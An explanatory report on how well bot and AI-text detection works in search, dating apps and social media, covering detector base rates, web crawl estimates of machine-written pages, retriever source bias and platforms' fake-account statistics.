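# Bots and AI-written content in search, dating and social media: how well detection works and what verified-human filtering could do

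## What a bot is, and three things a check can establish

Search engines rank pages, dating apps propose profiles and social networks order posts, all relying on text, links, photographs and votes from people they never meet. Software can supply all of these too. Some of this software does useful work openly, but some poses as a person to sell, defraud or persuade. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, language models (programs that produce fluent text on request) have also made it easy to fill pages, profiles and posts with text that no person wrote. Services have mostly tried to detect bots and machine-written text. An alternative is to let people prove they are human or attach proof of origin to what they publish.

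The word "bot" has been used for many different things. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) lists crawlers that index the web for search engines, chatbots going back to the 1960s, home computers that malware uses to send spam, scripts that tidy Wikipedia, and automated accounts on Twitter. Some writers also use it for "sockpuppets", fake identities that a person runs by hand. This ambiguity causes mistakes. Security companies have reported that bots make up more than half of all web traffic, and papers on social media sometimes open with that figure, although it mostly counts crawlers and scrapers, which don't communicate with people.

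Specialists in social networks do not agree on what a bot is either. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, gives one definition that covers only automated accounts and another that includes semi-automatic ones, and it lists "cyborgs" as a separate type. The simplest and most workable definition is that a bot is an account or client that software runs, whether or not a language model writes its text. (A client is any program that connects to a service, such as a browser.) AI-written content is text produced mostly by a language model, whether a person or a bot posts it.

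### Three questions that come apart

A check on a post or profile can test for authorship (whether a machine wrote the text), automation (whether software runs the account) or personhood (whether a distinct person is behind the account and is not also behind dozens of others). An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other two, as the cases below show.

| Case | Machine-made content? | Software runs the account? | A distinct person behind it? |
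|---|---|---|---|
| Scam worker pasting in ChatGPT replies | Yes | No | No |
| Paid operator playing dozens of women | No | No | No |
| Network that reposts real people's posts | No | Yes | No |
| Labelled app on Reddit | Sometimes | Yes | No, and it does not pretend otherwise |
| Man who phones with an AI copy of his own voice | Yes | No | Yes |

Detection works worst on paid operators, people hired to write messages as invented characters. *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2023) follows an undercover reporter who joined Texting Factory, a company that staffs sex-chat sites, and sent 130 messages as dozens of invented women. The reporter earned €7.85, about 6 cents a message, while customers paid more than a dollar for each of theirs. The company required good spelling and at least 75 characters per message, and it punished copying and pasting, so workers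 had to write each message afresh. Different workers played each character over time, and one man had been talking to the same character for three years. Even perfect tests for machine-written text and automation would have flagged nothing, because a person wrote and sent each message.

Only one of those answers changes when scam workers use ChatGPT. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In these scams, operators, many of them trafficking victims, spend weeks winning a target's trust, then steer the target to a fake investment site. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. An operator pastes in the victim's latest messages, asks for a reply and copies it back into the chat. ChatGPT writes the reply, but a human runs the account and the persona is invented.

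A bot can also post text that humans wrote. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, imagine a network of accounts in which AI reads real people's posts and reposts those that suit its owner's politics. When such accounts only "like" a post or follow someone, there is no text to examine. Their most sympathetic example is a man who lost fluent speech after a medical incident and now makes phone calls through an AI version of his own voice. Companies that screen out synthetic voices because so many belong to scammers also turn him away, though he is a real customer.

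Some bots are openly labelled as automated. In March 2026 Reddit announced that permitted automated accounts would carry an "App" label. The announcement's headline was "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as quoted by PPC Land (2026). Developers can register their software to receive the label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). A labelled account would fail any test of whether it is human, but it deceives nobody, because users can see that it is automated. A site that banned all bots would lose these accounts and the work they do.

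### What spam exploits in each setting

Which of the three questions matters most depends on what the spammer is trying to get.

Spammers in search want a high position in the results. A search engine ranks a page partly by how well its text fits the query and partly by how other sites treat it, mainly whether they link to it. A spammer can manipulate both by writing pages to fit popular queries and planting links on other sites. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe one way to plant links easily, using programs that crawl the web for open comment sections and post to them in bulk. A web page often has no account that anyone could inspect, and in that case a search engine can check only authorship and the site's reputation.

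A dating app profile puts a spammer in front of strangers, and a match opens a private conversation in which no other user can see what is happening or post a warning. The insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues then moved promising targets to encrypted messaging apps, where the platform could not monitor the conversation. More profiles find more victims, but a single convincing profile can do all the damage to one person.

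Feeds promote posts that accounts vote for, like, repost or reply to, so anyone who controls many accounts can raise or bury a post without writing anything. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount that when activists in Russia used Twitter to discuss the presidential election in 2011, a bot campaign flooded their hashtags and drowned out the discussion. A vote count is useful only if it shows how many people voted, so personhood is the most important thing to check in a feed.

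These methods all predate language models, which made the writing cheaper. Spammers used to choose between a script and a worker. A script could send the same message a million times but gave filters a repeated pattern to match, while a worker could answer what the other person had written but had to be paid. Adler and colleagues argue that this dependence on human labour had limited both the scale and the quality of online deception. A model can produce varied, responsive text without a worker.

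Whether a language model saves money depends on what it replaces. Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that ran entirely on language models, and insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Forced labour costs very little, so a model is probably a better deal for a spammer who pays wages or who could never have afforded staff to hold conversations. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds to move towards full automation as prices fall.

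### Why rare bots make detectors look worse

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of real people, or of human-written texts, that it wrongly flags. Its recall is the share of bots, or of AI-written texts, that it catches. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer, a tool that many social scientists used to score Twitter accounts for bot-likeness, on accounts they already knew to be human or bots (*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, 2022). It flagged 12% of Nobel laureates as bots, which is its false-positive rate for that group. It classified 60.7% of the bots in a public catalogue as human, so its recall there was about 39%.

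Neither number answers the question that a moderator has, which is how many of the flagged accounts really are bots. That share is the precision. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, the share of bots in the population under examination. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a good detector, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, checks a million accounts. If 4% of them are bots, about the share of fake accounts that Meta has estimated for Facebook, the detector flags 38,000 of the 40,000 bots. It also wrongly flags 19,200 of the 960,000 people. So 66% of the 57,200 flagged accounts are bots.

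If bots instead make up 0.5% of the accounts, the same detector catches 4,750 of the 5,000 bots and flags 19,900 of the 995,000 people. Precision falls to 19%, so about four out of five flagged accounts belong to real people. Better recall would hardly help, because only 250 bots remain to be caught. Raising precision to 90% at this base rate would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one person in 1,900.

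This is why a detector's score on a research benchmark is a poor guide to how it will perform on other populations. *Unsupervised Social Bot Detection via Structural Information Theory* (2024) reports accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because its data contain roughly as many bots as people. Accuracy is a fair summary for such data, but in a population with 0.5% bots, a detector that never flags anyone is 99.5% accurate.

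Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured the effect on a real tool, Botometer. They took accounts already labelled as people or bots, by themselves or earlier researchers, and resampled them into a population of 100,000 with 15% bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter. At a strict cut-off taken from a published study, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and only 59% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 2.5%. With a mix of German politicians and known bots, just 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

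A strict cut-off buys precision at the cost of recall, and a lenient one does the reverse. For a platform this is a choice about which mistake it minds more. For a researcher who wants to know how many bots there are, it is a trap, and Gallwitz and Kreil set out why. The rule that makes the fewest errors calls an account a bot when

p(bot) × p(*x* | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(*x* | human)

where *x* stands for everything the detector observes about the account. The base rate p(bot) is already in the rule. Moving the cut-off amounts to assuming a different base rate, so a study that counts the accounts above its cut-off partly measures its own assumption. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored the Twitter followers of Germany's main parties, one published cut-off made 51.8% of them bots and the commonest cut-off made it 67%. The circle would matter little if bots and people looked almost entirely different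 to the detector. Botometer's scores for the two overlapped heavily. A count of bots therefore deserves little trust unless somebody has checked a sample of the flagged accounts by hand.

### Sybil attacks, and two proposals that do not look for the machine

Many of the cases above are Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many identities in a system that treats each as a separate person or machine. The name dates from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which applied it to networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers for safety. If one computer poses as all of the strangers, every copy is in the same place and the file is no safer than a single copy would be. Similarly, upvotes from fifty accounts with one owner show only one person's approval. An operator with dozens of profiles can carry out the attack by hand, without software, and running a single labelled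 bot does not count as one. *The Sybil Attack* also proves that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds only a limited number of such accounts. It directly targets the Sybil attack. Adler and colleagues propose a version called a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, and the holder can show a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. It settles personhood but leaves the other two questions open, because a credential holder can still paste in AI-written text or hand the account over to software. The holder cannot easily pose as a thousand people, though. Verified-human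 filtering means admitting, ranking or showing only accounts or sources with proof that a person stands behind them. It replaces one kind of false positive with another, since it shuts out real people who cannot get the proof. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, as Adler and colleagues note, and a credential built on such documents would exclude them.

Provenance filtering selects content by where it came from. Provenance is a record of who or what made a piece of content and how it was changed. A camera can attach a signed record to a photograph, an image generator can attach one that marks its output as synthetic, and a search engine or a reader can keep a list of sources to trust. However, anyone can remove such a record, and some websites do so automatically to protect their users' privacy. Adler and colleagues point out that removal undermines labels on synthetic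 images more than records on genuine photographs. A synthetic image without its label passes as unmarked, which is what a deceiver wants. A genuine photograph only loses its evidence of origin, although readers who have learned to expect a record may distrust any picture without one.

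## Machine-written pages on the web and in search results: crawls and audits

Researchers studying spam in search have mostly asked how much of the web's text comes from language models and how much of that text reaches people who search. Recent estimates of the machine-written share range from a tenth of pages to three-quarters, mainly because the studies counted different things.

### How much of the web is machine-written

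The most detailed count of new articles is Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026. Graphite is a search-optimisation firm that advises companies on how to get traffic from Google and chatbots. It drew 55,400 addresses at random from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of public web pages. Each page had to be in English, with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It also needed "article" markup, hidden code that identifies the page type for search engines, and Graphite's own classifier had to label it an article or a listicle.

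Three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, then scored every article. With Pangram and Copyleaks, an article counted as "primarily AI-generated" if more of it was machine-written than human-written. With GPTZero, it counted if it was labelled "AI" or "mixed". Graphite averaged the three results for each quarter. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 48% within two years. It then stayed level, at 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest once they saw how badly such articles ranked.

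Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reported a lower share in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each page. They ran only the longest paragraph of each page through a version of Pangram, provided it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

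Graphite's share at that time was already close to 50%. The difference probably comes from which pages were sampled. A site that publishes a thousand articles a month can appear in Graphite's sample many times, whereas Dolezal and colleagues took one address per site. Graphite also required dates and markup, which probably favours publishers who want search traffic, and they have the most to gain from mass production. A plumber's home page can appear in Dolezal and colleagues' sample but not in Graphite's. Definitions cannot explain the difference, because Dolezal and colleagues also counted AI-assisted text, which should have raised their figure, and Pangram found such text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles.

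Both of those studies describe new pages, but much of the web is older. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology, so the 35% figure describes an unusual minority.

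In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest count, of 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages now contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
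| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 32.8% |
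| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24% |

Counting every page that includes some AI content gives a much higher number. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-optimisation tools, in which 74% of new pages met that definition. People also use models to outline, draft or polish their own writing, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out, so any cut-off between human and machine text is partly arbitrary.

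### Correcting for the detectors' mistakes

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that a machine wrote, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Write *p* for the true share, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

observed share = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

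*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Graphite used a single detector, Surfer, for the 2025 edition of its study. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of articles written by the model GPT-4o, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). If Surfer flags 49.9% of articles, correcting for those error rates gives an estimated AI-written share of 48% (0.457 / 0.952).

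The 2026 edition gives newer error rates. Graphite ran its three detectors on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and they flagged 1.7% on average as AI-written. It also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed 1.1% on average. Errors this small hardly affect the estimate when about half of all articles are AI-written, and correcting for them changes the AI-written share from 49.9% to 49.6%.

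Recall is the less certain of the two rates. Graphite's test articles were unedited output from a model given a short summary and a prompt. Graphite acknowledges that it did not test human-edited drafts or text from other models. If recall on real web articles were 80%, an observed share of 49.9% would mean a true share of about 60% with the 2025 false-positive rate, or 62% with the newer one.

There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram, a free detector from the company that makes Pangram, on the RAID benchmark, whose texts come largely from models of around 2023. It caught 72% of the AI-written texts. The reported overlap between its misses and those of the commercial Pangram 4 implies that Pangram 4 caught about 87%. If Graphite's count also caught 87% of AI-written texts, its 49.9% would mean a true share of about 57%.

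But a low recall that stays constant cannot produce a plateau, because correcting for it changes every quarter's figure in the same way and a flat line stays flat. If the true share had risen from 50% to 60% between early 2025 and early 2026, recall would have had to fall from about 99% to 82% to hide the growth. The worst result in Graphite's tests was Copyleaks missing 4.9% of the articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a recall of 95.1%. The plateau therefore looks real for articles written entirely by a model, but the detectors could still have missed a shift towards edited drafts.

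The plateau Graphite found does not extend to the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The overall share can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, because old pages disappear. But if half of all new pages were AI-written and they replaced old ones at a steady pace, growth would slow as the overall share approached half. The acceleration suggests that pages are being replaced faster, or that AI text is spreading among pages that Graphite leaves out.

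The second explanation fits where the growth took place. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The 99% of sites with the lowest scores accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. They include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor, businesses that need a few pages of text and may never publish a dated article.

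Pew's word counts, which don't rely on a detector, also suggest that machine-written text is increasing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in early 2025 to 11.2 in early 2026. However, the rise may be due to newer models using more em dashes.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% reported by Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, since both teams applied Open Pangram to English pages from Common Crawl. Pew didn't correct its figure for detector errors, but doing so with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 72% only raises it to about 13%. Pew also used a stricter cut-off, which probably missed more AI text. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the cut-off used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Pew ran the detector on all the text on a page, which can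 include menus and footers, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters.

It is unclear how much each choice matters. Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall estimate, but that covers only the uncertainty within their model. They did confirm that the early flags were mistakes by running Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, of which it flagged two.

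### How much of it reaches people who search

For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten categories in June 2025 and ran the English articles and listicles through Surfer's AI detector. It classed 14% as AI-generated and the rest as human-written. Among those in the top position, only 7% were classed as AI-generated. A 2024 edition, which used a different detector, found 12% in Google's results.

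Surfer's false positives affect these figures far more than they affected the 50% figure. Correcting for a false-positive rate of 4.2% lowers the 14% to about 10%, which means more than a quarter of the flagged articles are probably human-written. The same correction lowers the 7% at the top position to about 3%.

Graphite compares the 14% with its finding that half of new articles are AI-generated and concludes that such content does not perform in search. The comparison is unfair because search results include articles of every age, many of which predate ChatGPT. A fairer comparison would use the AI-written share of all articles online in mid-2025, which none of these studies measured. For pages in general, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 5.5% of English pages on .com sites in early 2025, while the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply about 16% of English-only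 pages at the start of that year. Given those figures, an AI-written share of 10% or 14% in Google's results does not look like evidence that Google strongly filters AI content.

Graphite's second test is more convincing. For each search term that returned both human-written and AI-written articles, the researchers picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human-written article tended to rank higher, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than once in a million trials.

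That still does not show that Google detects machine-written text and ranks it lower. Search engines reward links, and AI text is most common on sites with few of them, so an algorithm that used only links would rank AI-written pages lower without testing who wrote them. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 27.5% for pages on the least-linked tier of sites and 11.6% for pages on the roughly 900 most-linked sites. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. Graphite itself cautions that ranking depends on many hidden variables.

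### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Google allows AI-written pages but prohibits "scaled content abuse", "no matter how it's created". The term means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help anyone. Google's examples include generating pages with AI without adding value, rewording text scraped from other sites, and spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is. Offending sites may rank lower or be left out of results. Google finds them with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. Its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its own search as well.

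Google also pays people to grade samples of search results, PPC Land (2026) reports. Since April 2025, Google has instructed these raters in its guidelines to look for pages whose main content comes from AI tools, and they can give those pages the lowest rating.

Google does some of its enforcement through "spam updates", which are batches of changes to its automated systems. The March 2026 update took less than a day to roll out, and Google called it "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). The third spam update of the year began on 18 August (Sanjay B Consulting, 2026).

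The search consultancy GSQi described several sites that the August update hit. One earned commissions by sending shoppers to other companies' products. A detector typically rated the long blocks of text at the bottom of its pages at least 97% likely to be AI-generated. The site disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 queries, but its business model could have broken Google's rules regardless of who wrote the text. The marketing firm Return On Now (2026) notes that Google never said the update targeted AI content and that the reports of losses are anecdotal. Consultants mostly hear from sites that lost traffic, so their cases cannot show what share of mass-produced pages Google catches.

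Spammers whose own sites lack links can post on sites that have them. Some posted on the relaunched link-sharing site Digg for that reason, and others pay to put pages on established news or education sites. Google has had a rule against such paid placements since 2024, but it weakened enforcement in the European Economic Area after talks with the European Commission, as its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced in August. Google may now rank these pages separately from the host site there, so that a casino page competes with other casino pages without help from the host's reputation. Elsewhere, reviewers can still penalise such pages by hand.

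### Whether ranking models favour machine-written text

Before a search engine or chatbot ranks passages in detail, a program called a retriever picks candidates from a huge collection. A neural retriever converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then scores the passage by the inner product of the two lists, which is high when they point in similar directions. Several research groups have found that neural retrievers often score machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias.

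Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with versions rewritten by a language model. They measured each kind's share of the top five places, giving more weight to higher places, and subtracted the machine share from the human share. A score of −0.1 therefore means machine-written passages took 55% of the weighted places.

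Five of the retrievers, trained on queries paired with passages marked as relevant, favoured the machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Their scores ranged from −0.01 to −0.34, so the machine-written share ran from just over half to about two-thirds. The other eight, which included general-purpose models and models trained without relevance labels, gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human writing.

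To test whether the training caused the bias, Huang and colleagues took three of the models trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with labelled passages. All three shifted towards favouring machine-written text. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever, one of the three, went from +0.28, a clear lean towards human writing, to +0.01. Lengthening the machine-written passages, which had often been shorter, did not reverse the bias.

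Their explanation is that retrievers learn more than relevance from the labels. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be easier for a language model to predict word by word, and to use slightly more specific vocabulary. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that has learned to favor these features will also favor machine-written text.

The two features cannot fully explain the bias, since their correlations with retrieval scores were tiny, at most 0.033 in size. Huang and colleagues found better evidence in the vectors, where the average shift from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one points in much the same direction as the shift from a human-written passage to its machine-written version. Removing that direction from the vectors reduced the bias, as did choosing training examples whose relevant and irrelevant passages were more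 alike in style.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older retrieval methods that match keywords do not show the bias consistently. It also notes that these methods are still widely used for large collections because they are fast. Commercial search engines also weigh links and a site's reputation, which may be why Graphite found AI-written articles ranking lower even though some retrievers favour them. The bias probably matters more in systems that rely heavily on a neural retriever, such as a company chatbot that searches a collection of documents.

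Huang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If retrievers favour generated passages, models that write from retrieved text will draw on more of them and add more generated text to the text available for retrieval. Their experiments measured the preference at a single point in time, so they do not show how fast the loop would run or whether other ranking signals would stop it.

### What AI answers cite

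In a February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. Each summary draws on a few sources, so a poor source can influence readers more than it would in a list of ten links.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 16% of their cited sources were AI-generated. The systems cited a few sites repeatedly and many others only rarely. Graphite got a similar result from about 1,000 questions derived from its search terms. Of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, 18% were AI-generated, or roughly 14% after correction for Surfer's errors.

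Allaham and Diakopoulos worry that readers will trust a synthetic source as much as an official one, because the answer blends both into one text. This concern is reasonable, particularly for health queries. But their percentage describes who wrote the sources, not whether the sources are accurate, and an AI-written page can summarise a clinical guideline correctly.

### Whether readers get worse results

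None of these studies measured harm directly by having people run the same searches with and without AI-written pages and comparing what they learned. The available evidence concerns the quality of the pages themselves.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether web pages became less accurate as AI text spread. They had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked the claims up. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher rate of false claims (the correlation was −0.19, with a *p*-value of 0.27), though most of the US adults they surveyed believed the opposite. The test was weak because it compared only about 33 monthly averages, few enough to miss a modest effect, and did not directly compare the error rates of AI-written and human-written pages.

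They did find that the pages had become more alike. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, AI-written pages resembled one another 33% more than human-written pages did, and their tone was about twice as positive. Similarity makes search results less useful, since ten results that make the same points are little more helpful than one.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. Those articles had fewer references than other new ones and fewer connections to the rest of the encyclopedia, which makes their claims harder to check. But the difference may be due as much to the people using AI as to the AI itself, since hasty contributors write thin articles with or without it.

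## Bots on social media: platforms' own counts and recorded cases

Only the company that runs a social network can see the devices, network addresses and sign-up records behind its accounts, so nearly every figure for fake accounts comes from a company describing its own service. Some of these figures are estimates of how many fake accounts are in use, and others are counts of how many the company removed. News reports often present the removal counts as estimates of fake accounts in use.

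### What Meta's percentages measure

According to Meta's *Annual Report 2023*, about 4% of Facebook's monthly users in the last quarter of 2023 were false accounts and about 10% were duplicates. These are the figures people quote most, and *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a proposal for websites that admit only visitors a person vouches for, still gives them in the present tense. The 2023 report was the last before Meta stopped reporting Facebook's monthly users to investors.

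The two figures count duplicate and false accounts, which are not necessarily bots. Meta defines a duplicate as an account that someone keeps in addition to a main one, and many are presumably harmless. A false account is either a personal profile that someone made for a business or a pet, which should have been a page, or a "violating" account, meant for spam or other uses that break the rules. Meta did not say how much of the 4% was violating accounts, and people can run those by hand, so the share of bots could be anywhere below 4%.

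To find duplicates, Meta's staff checked a limited sample of accounts for signals such as similar user names and identical IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. This works for finding a person who forgot a password and signed up again, but someone mounting a Sybil attack has good reason to vary both signals.

Since then Meta has given investors a single figure for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter filing, less than 5% of the services' daily users in late 2025 "consisted solely of violating accounts". The figure a year earlier, in Meta's *Annual Report 2024*, was less than 3%.

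Meta attributes the rise to a change of method, which included new data and more weight on recent activity. The two filings show part of this change. In 2024 Meta excluded anyone who had an account that followed the rules, but now that account has to be active. A spammer with an abandoned real profile would therefore be counted now but not in 2024. The rise isn't evidence that bots became more common, though it doesn't rule that out.

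The word "solely" matters more than the percentage, because Meta tries to work out which accounts belong to the same person and counts them as one. If it links forty spam profiles to a man who also chats with his family on WhatsApp, he adds nothing to the 5%. If he has no genuine account, the forty together count as one. This method suits advertisers, who want to know how many people they can reach, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many of the accounts that liked a post are real.

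The figures Meta publishes for Facebook alone are better for that purpose. Meta includes them in its reports under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, next to the number of fake accounts it acted against. One report covers the first two quarters of 2025, and Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers the other two.

| Quarter | Fake accounts acted against | Estimated fake share of Facebook |
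|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The switch from monthly to daily users halfway through the year makes the apparent rise from 3% to 5% hard to interpret. Spam accounts may log in more or less often than people do, so the same accounts could make up a different share of daily users than of monthly users.

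The reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem. According to Meta's filings, people look at sampled accounts and decide which ones seem inauthentic, so their results need the same correction for errors as a software detector's. Suppose the reviewers reported that 5% of accounts were fake. The true share would be about 8% if they recognised half of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones, or about 2% if they recognised 90% and wrongly flagged 3%. Meta gives neither error rate in its filings, and it warns that the actual number may "vary significantly" from its estimate. Reviewers probably also miss more fakes now that a language model can write a plausible profile, which could hide a real increase in fake accounts.

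### Why removals do not show how many bots remain

Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, when it had 2.38 billion monthly users (Segarra, 2019, *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year*). The NZ Herald reported Facebook as saying that the removed accounts were "never considered active", so they were never part of the user total, and the two figures can't be used to work out what share of users were fake. Spammers were creating profiles in batches, and Facebook was deleting them before they did much.

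Facebook's removal counts also leave out sign-ups it blocks at the first stage, because it blocks whole ranges of IP addresses and cannot know how many accounts would have come from them (Facebook, 2019). It said it prevents millions of accounts a day. If Facebook blocked more attackers at that stage, its removals would fall even if the attackers were trying just as hard. LinkedIn publishes the number of fake accounts it stops at registration, and TikTok has published similar counts, so differences between platforms' figures can result from where each one starts counting.

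Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before any user has seen their posts, but this figure has the same limits. PPC Land (2026) first presented it as a sign of how vast the problem was, then added a note that it reflected a long-standing operation, not an increase.

A little arithmetic shows what is missing. If bots arrive about as fast as Reddit removes them, then

bots present = removals per day × average days before removal

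Reddit's announcement did not include how long these accounts last on average before removal, so it can't be used to calculate how many exist at any moment. At 100,000 removals a day, an average life of one hour would mean about 4,200 accounts at a time, and an average life of 30 days would mean 3 million, on a site with 121 million daily users. Neither estimate includes bots that Reddit never catches.

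Facebook's 2025 figures show only a loose connection between the number of fake accounts removed and the estimated share of accounts that are fake. Between the first and second quarters, removals fell by almost a third while the estimated share rose from 3% to 4%. In the last quarter, both rose. An increase in removals could mean that detection improved, or that someone registered a large batch of fake accounts that were easy to detect.

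Meta (2026) also told a committee of the British Parliament that its systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted against in late 2025 before any user reported them. This figure covers only the accounts Meta had found, so it does not measure recall. It would still be 99.9% if another hundred million fake accounts had gone unnoticed by both Meta and its users.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta calls this figure "enforcement precision", but precision usually means the share of removals that were correct, which can't be calculated without the total number of removals. Meta instead divided its mistakes by everything people posted. It puts that total at hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% could be hundreds of millions of wrongly removed posts. The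 figure also excludes accounts, where a wrongful removal harms the user more. One person wrote on Reddit that she lost an Instagram account to a false bot flag and couldn't recover it even after sending in videos of herself.

Raw counts are also a poor guide to harm. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, equal to about 0.3% of the 3.5 billion fake accounts that Facebook acted against that year. The six covert influence networks that Meta described in early 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts between them, too few to visibly change the total.

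Removing an operation does not necessarily end it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and describes scam operations surfacing in new countries after sustained action against compounds in Southeast Asia. If an operator returns with new accounts and the platform removes those too, both sets count toward its removal total.

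### Automated traffic is not automated posting

Porcelli cites two recent measurements behind the claim that bots outnumber people online. Thales, which sells protection against bots, put automated traffic at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found that people made 47% of the requests for web pages on its network. Bots other than AI crawlers made 44%, leaving about 9% for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies.

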